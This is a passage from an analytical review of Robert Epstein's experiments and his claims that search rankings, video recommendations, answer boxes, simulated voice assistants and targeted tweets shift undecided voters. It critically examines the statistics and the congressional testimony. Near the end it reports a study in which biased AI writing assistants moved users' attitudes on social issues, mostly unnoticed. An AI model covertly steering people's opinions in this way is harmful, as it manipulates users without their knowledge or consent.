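DoodleTube also offered only election videos, whereas real YouTube users can watch something else. In the first experiment, 37% of participants said they had never used YouTube for information about political or ideological topics. Epstein and Flores acknowledge that many people don't use YouTube this way and that they didn't check how long the changes lasted. They argue that repeated exposure would make the real effect larger, and research on biased search results gives this some support. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, published in 2025, the VMP rose from 14.3% after one biased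 search to 22.6% after three.

PLOS ONE republished the video paper in January 2025 because it had left Flores off the author list. The journal's *Correction* (2025) reports no change to the data or findings.

### Can a single answer change a vote?

Epstein and colleagues measured the answer bot effect (ABE) in three experiments with 1,736 participants, using answer boxes above search results and a simulated voice assistant:

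| What participants saw or heard | VMP | Showed awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: biased search results, no answer box | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Experiment 1: biased search results and answer box | 48.7% | 27.2% |
| Experiment 2: neutral search results, biased answer box | 38.6% | 12.5% or 19.3% |
| Experiment 3: one spoken answer | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| Experiment 3: four spoken answers | 59.5% | 23.5% |
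| Experiment 3: four spoken answers, second one masked | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| Experiment 3: six spoken answers | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| Experiment 3: six spoken answers, second one masked | 50.0% | 7.1% |

The paper gives two figures for awareness in Experiment 2.

The answer boxes were blunt, and one began with "Tony Abbott is the better candidate". Adding a box to search results with the same bias made no significant difference to votes, but people clicked on fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25. A biased box above neutral results did shift votes. On the 11-point scale, this shift was less than half as large as the one produced by biased results without a box (0.89 points compared with 1.96), although the VMP of 38.6% makes the box look almost as powerful.

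In Experiment 3, participants chose questions from a list of ten, and a simulated Alexa called Dyslexa answered aloud. Epstein and colleagues gave both bias groups nearly identical answers with the candidates' names switched. One answer, attributed to "recent media reports", was that the favoured candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. An American who believed this would have an obvious reason to prefer the favoured candidate. Like the quiz experiment, this one measures how far people act on a claim they cannot check.

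More answers moved more votes, but they also made the bias easier to notice. In the masked version, the second answer favoured the other candidate. With four questions, this mask sharply reduced awareness of the bias and left the VMP almost unchanged, but it weakened the effect on the 11-point scale, where the shift fell from 2.42 to 1.48 points.

### Which targeted messages moved the most votes?

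*What would happen if Twitter sent consequential messages* (Epstein, Tyagi and Wang, 2023) reports four experiments, with 2,133 participants, on the targeted messaging effect (TME), the effect of messages sent only to chosen users. Everyone scrolled through a mock Twitter feed of 30 tweets about protecting Australia that on balance favoured neither Morrison nor Shorten. In the first three experiments, the bias groups also saw five invented alerts that appeared to come from Twitter itself. In one, the less favoured candidate was charged with driving under the influence, and in another, the favoured candidate received an honorary doctorate. The researchers switched the candidates' names for the other bias group.

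Five alerts produced the largest shift, a VMP of 87.0%. They looked like ordinary tweets, with the headline "Breaking News" and Twitter's blue checkmark. The figure is for the 287 people in the bias groups who scrolled through more than half of the feed. Among the 49 who scrolled less, the VMP was 59.3%. Epstein and colleagues write that a shift of 87% could turn an even split into more than 90/10. Among the 287, the favoured candidate started with less than half of the votes, and the test statistics imply a final share of between 80% and 85%.

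The VMP was 61.7% without the checkmark and 81.1% with the checkmark, a blue background and a red headline. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the checkmark adds credibility and that alerts work best when they blend in. The results on their 11-point scale don't support either conclusion. Average support for the favoured candidate reached 2.64 points both with and without the checkmark, and the conspicuous alerts produced a slightly larger shift than the ones that blended in (2.92 points against 2.84).

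In the fourth experiment, each person in the bias groups saw only one alert. Among those who scrolled through most of the feed, a negative alert about one candidate had a VMP of 51.2%, compared with 15.6% for a positive alert about the other. Negativity may be only part of the reason, since a drunk-driving charge is probably more relevant to choosing a prime minister than an honorary doctorate is. Among the 17 people who scrolled less, the negative alert had a VMP of 100%, which means that support doubled. The test statistic implies that only six of them switched, although Epstein and colleagues write, based on the VMP, that the alert "shifted all" of them.

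In the first experiment, only 7 of the 336 people in the bias groups (2.1%) expressed concern about bias. However, 113 of the 336 mentioned the damaging news in their comments, and some gave it as their reason for distrusting the candidate. These people knew the news had influenced them but didn't know it was false.

The experiments compare people who saw the alerts with people who did not, so they measure how persuasive the alerts are, but not whether a platform could send them to selected users without anyone else finding out. A candidate would quickly deny a false report of a criminal charge, and reporters could check it. Epstein and colleagues also worry about reminders to vote that reach only one party's supporters. Those would be harder to spot, but they would work by raising turnout, which none of the four experiments measured.

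## Do the experiments show that platforms sway real elections unnoticed?

Epstein claims that slanted content can change people's choices in an experiment, that platforms slant their content on purpose, and that this has changed the results of real elections. The experiments test only the first claim. For the other two, Epstein relies on a project that records what platforms show voters and on estimates of how many votes the slant would move.

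### What has Epstein told legislators?

Epstein made all three claims to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on December 13, 2023. He testified that in 2016 Google "alone shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton", and that without monitoring it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. Clinton won the popular vote in 2016 by 2.8 million votes (Lucas, 2019, *4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*). In May 2024, Epstein told a Texas Senate committee that Google had secretly changed the outcome of hundreds of elections, including the 2020 presidential election.

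Epstein's evidence of intent is mostly about what people at Google wanted. He told the US Senate about a leaked video of a company meeting held after Donald Trump's victory, in which, by his account, Google's leaders said they would not let Trump win again. He has also pointed out that about 96% of Google employees' campaign donations in 2016 went to Clinton. This suggests a motive but doesn't show that anyone changed the search rankings.

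### Where does the figure of 2.6 million votes come from?

The figure goes back to a study of the 2016 election that Epstein and Robertson wrote up in a June 2017 white paper, which AIBRT self-published. According to Kruzel (2019), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, they recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and collected their election-related searches over the 25 days before the vote. Workers on a crowdsourcing website rated the search results for bias, and on average the results favoured Clinton.

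The study became famous on August 19, 2019, when Trump tweeted that Google had "manipulated from 2.6 million to 16 million votes" for Clinton. Clinton replied that the study was "debunked" and based on 21 undecided voters. Epstein objected to both in 18 tweets, collected in AIBRT's *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019* (2019). He wrote that his range was 2.6 to 10.4 million votes, based on 13,207 searches and the 98,044 web pages they linked to. He also wrote that he had found no such bias on Bing or Yahoo.

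Clinton's description was misleading, because the study measured the slant of search results, not the opinions of 21 people. But its thousands of searches show only what 95 people saw, which is a weak basis for an estimate about a whole country.

Epstein also wrote that he had never said Google "deliberately" manipulated the election, and that intent didn't matter because biased results would shift votes either way. That position is reasonable, but he no longer keeps to it. In his 2023 testimony, he said Google shifted the votes "using subliminal techniques", and he presented the bottom of his 2019 range as a minimum that Google had definitely reached.

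Google denied the accusation. "We have never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment," a spokesman told Kruzel. The Next Web's headline, *Google disproves Trump’s accusation of vote manipulation*, overstates this, since a company's denial doesn't disprove an accusation against it.

Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School complained to Kruzel that the researchers never defined a biased page of results and left the judgment to anonymous raters. He also criticised them for discarding the searches of Gmail users, which had shown less bias. The researchers suspected that Google had identified these participants and sent them neutral results, but they had no direct evidence of this, and dropping the less biased data raises the average. Epstein and Robertson had done something similar in India, where they recalculated the effect without 56 people who had shifted in the opposite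 direction to the bias.

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms and the news at Northwestern University, said that the white paper gave too little information to judge how the researchers calculated votes from search results. Kruzel asked Epstein for the formula and got no answer.

Both of Epstein's ranges may come from the shifts of 20% to 80% that he usually cites when summarising the 2015 study. In each range, the upper figure is about four times the lower one. Taking 20% and 80% of 13 million people gives exactly 2.6 and 10.4 million, and taking the same percentages of just under 32 million gives 6.4 and 25.5 million. If this guess is right, the upper figures apply the vote manipulation power (VMP) of one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the 2015 study, to every undecided voter. Both ranges would also be wrong to use the VMP as the share of voters who change sides.

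### What does the monitoring project show?

Epstein's team has monitored every national election since 2016, on a growing scale. Volunteers let software record the search results, video recommendations and reminders that appear on their computers. Epstein compares this to the way Nielsen measures television audiences. The approach makes sense because platforms personalise what they show, and an outsider can't see it any other way.

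| Date | Panel | Records preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 election | 95 people | 13,207 searches |
| 2022 midterms | 2,742 voters in 10 swing states | 2.5 million |
| December 2023 | more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states | 66 million |
| May 2024 | more than 14,500 voters | 90 million |
| March 2025 | more than 16,000 voters | 120 million |

The last three rows are running totals for the nationwide system.

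Epstein reported that in Texas, Google was showing liberally biased search results to liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, and YouTube was recommending liberally biased videos to voters at twice the rate expected by chance. Chance is the wrong comparison, because a ranking system with no political aim will show more liberal content if liberal outlets publish more, or if more people link to them and watch them. In the answer bot paper, which Epstein attached to his Senate testimony, he and his colleagues wrote that a liberal slant in Google's news boxes could come from its algorithms "or simply because left-leaning news stories are more numerous". The same two explanations are possible for the slant in the monitoring data.

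Epstein's claim about voter registration is potentially stronger, because nobody has to judge whether a reminder is slanted. He testified that Google was sending registration reminders to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. This would be serious evidence of targeting if it held among people of the same age, in the same state, who used Google equally often, but his testimony gives only the overall ratio.

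Epstein also argues that Google backs down when it knows it is being watched. He told the US Senate that after three senators wrote to Google's chief executive, the company removed the bias from its search results and stopped sending partisan reminders that same day. But the senators wrote in November 2020, the month of the presidential election, when reminders to vote would probably have stopped anyway. He later said that search results had become steadily less biased since his team announced its nationwide monitoring system in November 2023. Monitoring could explain this, but the news also changed over those months, and there was no unmonitored group for comparison. He counts both bias and its absence as evidence against Google, as he did with autocomplete in 2016.

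Even a complete record of what voters saw would not show how it affected their votes. The project also has not yet measured how consistently voters see content that favours one side. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein and colleagues wrote that their data might let them measure this "at some point" but that they could not yet give exact figures.

### Would the effects survive a real campaign?

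The main scientific objection to the vote estimates is that most of the experiments expose people only once to content about candidates they have never heard of. In a real campaign, voters know the candidates and hear from both sides for months. Epstein replies that real users meet the same bias dozens or hundreds of times, so his experiments may underestimate its power. Three studies from 2025 develop this reply.

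The first experiment in the multiple exposure paper is the most relevant because its candidates were Trump and Clinton. Epstein and colleagues ran it on May 9 and 10, 2016, with 528 Americans who said they had not yet decided how to vote. The participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10. Some searched the mock Google once. Others searched three times, seeing partly new results with the same slant each time, and answered the voting questions after every search.

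The VMP was 11.5% in the single-search group. In the other group it was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. The remaining experiments used Australian candidates. The papers don't give vote counts, but the VMPs and test statistics imply the following:

| Experiment | People in bias groups | Votes for favoured candidate: before → after first → second → third exposure | VMP after each exposure |
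|---|---|---|---|
| Mock Google, Trump and Clinton | 176 | 84 → 96 → 101 → 103 | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% |
| Mock Twitter, Australians | 322 | 165 → 247 → 267 → 279 | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% |
| Mock Alexa, Australians | 318 | 147 → 253 → 281 → 292 | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% |
| One exposure on each platform, Australians | 365 | 177 → 252 → 277 → 295 | 42.4%, 56.5%, 66.7% |

The Trump and Clinton experiment is Epstein's best evidence that biased rankings can move American voters who know the candidates. It also shows how much smaller the effect is among such voters. Three searches, lasting about 19 minutes in total, gained the favoured candidate 19 votes out of 176, or 11%. In the other group, a single search gained 11 votes out of 176, or about 6%.

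Epstein and colleagues call the effect of repetition "additive", but each exposure added less than the one before. With Trump and Clinton, the first search gained 12 votes, the second 5 and the third 2. In the Alexa experiment, so many people already favoured the candidate by the third round that few were left to persuade. That can't explain the Google result, because 73 of the 176 participants still preferred the other candidate at the end. These results are weak evidence that dozens or hundreds of exposures would keep adding votes.

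The evidence that repetition mattered with familiar candidates is weak. The three-search and single-search groups, of 176 people each, differed by 8 votes, which could easily be chance. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but its test compares VMPs, and the single-search group had more supporters of the favoured candidate to begin with (96 against 84), which lowers its VMP. On the 11-point voting scale, the single-search group moved by 0.62 points and the three-search group by 0.60 after all three searches. Within the three-search group, the shift on that scale did grow significantly, from 0.40 to 0.60. The researchers did not preregister their methods, and they randomly dropped 273 of 801 usable participants to make the groups equal in size, which made the results less precise.

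These results allow a rough check on the estimate of 2.6 million votes. If it does assume 13 million people, a net gain of 6 in 100 comes to about 800,000 votes, and a gain of 11 in 100 to about 1.4 million. Both totals are still large, but they assume that Google's real results were as one-sided as the mock ones and that nothing else countered their effect on these voters.

In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein and colleagues tested whether bias on different platforms adds up. Participants used the mock Google for up to five minutes, scrolled through a Twitter feed and asked a simulated Alexa one question, in random order. All three platforms favoured the same candidate. The Twitter feed included an invented alert that the other candidate had spent taxpayers' money on a holiday in Mexico. The VMP rose from 42.4% after the first platform to 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after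 the third. By then, the favoured candidate had about 81% of the votes.

The finding that the effects accumulate across such different kinds of content is useful. But the study had no group that met the same bias three times on one platform, so it doesn't show whether using several platforms adds anything beyond repetition. No participants saw platforms with opposing biases either, which Epstein and colleagues acknowledge might produce "only small or no effects". Voters in a campaign see conflicting messages all the time. Epstein replies that a candidate can't counteract a search engine's algorithm. That is true of the rankings themselves, but a candidate can still reach the same voters through advertising, news coverage and debates.

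The third study concerns the digital personalization effect (DPE), the extra influence of biased content tailored to the user. In the multiple exposure paper, Epstein and colleagues summarise its result as showing that personalising biased content "might triple its impact". This matters because platforms personalise content, while most of the other experiments show everyone in a group the same thing. But tripling can't be a general rule, because the VMP can't exceed 100% from an even split. Only an effect of 33% or less can triple, and most of the effects measured with Australian candidates are larger.

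The multiple exposure and multiple platforms studies also repeated the exposures within one session and didn't follow participants afterward, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. The multiple platforms researchers note that they don't know what would happen if the exposures were further apart. If the effect of a search fades within days, a bias in May would matter little in a November election unless it continued. Both studies measure what people say they would do, not whether or how they vote.

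The evidence on whether people notice is mixed. In the Trump and Clinton experiment, where the researchers did not mask the bias, 26.4% of participants in the bias groups appeared to detect it. The figure was 19.8% for Alexa and 5.5% for the three platforms together. It was 2.2% for Twitter, where the bias consisted of false news that participants could not check. As in the earlier experiments, these figures probably understate how many people noticed.

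### What have other researchers found?

An independent study of video recommendations found much less influence than Epstein did. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site built to resemble YouTube. The researchers gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, and measured their views on gun control and the minimum wage. The slanted recommendations had little effect on those views in the short term.

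This doesn't contradict the large shifts that Epstein and Flores measured on their mock YouTube, because the two designs are very different. Epstein and Flores asked people to choose between two unfamiliar candidates after watching videos that supplied nearly everything they knew about them, while Liu and colleagues asked about policies that Americans have argued over for years. Together, the results suggest that the order of videos has a large effect on people with no opinion but very little on those who already have one. Undecided voters in a real election fall somewhere in between. Like Epstein's experiments, this study can't rule out that months of slanted recommendations would have a larger effect.

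Research on writing assistants gives more support to the idea of unnoticed influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a social issue while an AI tool offered to complete their sentences with text that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and most did not notice the bias.

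The writing study shows that biased suggestions can change attitudes on real issues without most people noticing, but it does not replicate the search suggestion effect (SSE). Both the writing assistant and Google's autocomplete offer words as people type. However, the assistant supplies an argument, which people may adopt as their own, while Epstein's search suggestions changed votes only by sending people to different results.

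Most replications are of the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). The multiple exposure paper lists 13 works as full or partial replications of SEME, six of them by Epstein and his co-workers. Among the other seven, Pogacar and colleagues (2017) studied how search results influence decisions about medical treatments, which is close to Epstein's question. Eslami and colleagues (2017) studied rating platforms, not search engines. Draws and colleagues (2021) found that the order of balanced search results did not change attitudes on five debated topics, so their study is better described as a failed replication, at least for the effect of order alone.

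The multiple exposure paper and the multiple platforms paper cite only Epstein's own experiments on SSE, the opinion matching effect (OME) and the video manipulation effect (VME), and no independent replications. Independent support for SEME doesn't automatically apply to these three effects, because a false quiz score, for example, persuades people in a different way from a ranked list.

### How have scholars, the press and politicians responded?

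Epstein's experiments have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. According to AIBRT, the first paper, published in 2015, ranked in the top 1% of the scientific papers that the National Academy of Sciences monitored, and people had accessed or downloaded it more than 230,000 times by August 2023. The evidence about real elections, however, appears mainly in white papers, conference presentations and testimony, so Epstein's record of publishing in good journals does not mean that reviewers approved the claim of 2.6 million votes.

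Some critics dispute the measurements and others the conclusions. The multiple exposure paper acknowledges several of these critics. Katharina Zweig, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2017, argued that VMP is a poor measure of impact. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, and The Economist rejected the idea that Google's results are politically biased. Ramesh Srinivasan, in The Washington Post, noted that many other influences on voters could easily overwhelm a bias in search results. Epstein and colleagues answer that these articles were not peer reviewed and that repeated exposure may make the real effect larger than the one they measured. The lack of peer review doesn't address Zweig's point, which anyone can check with the vote counts.

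Epstein's articles have moved from mainstream outlets to conservative ones. AIBRT's list begins with pieces in Time, U.S. News & World Report and Politico, and includes two in USA Today from 2018 and 2019. Since 2020, the listed articles have appeared largely in conservative outlets such as The Epoch Times and the Daily Caller. Coverage of his work followed a similar path. Before Trump's 2019 tweet, the conservative website Townhall had run an article about the white paper and Fox Business had mentioned it on air, according to Kruzel.

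Epstein says that he leans left and supported Clinton, but his claims are most useful to politicians who already accuse Google of favouring Democrats. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2019, when Senator Ted Cruz questioned him at length, and again in 2023. He also appeared before Texas legislators in 2024 and 2025. He has asked lawmakers to make Google's search index public, so that competitors could build on it, and to support permanent monitoring. In Texas, he said that donors had given $4 million for the monitoring system and that making it permanent would cost $50 million.
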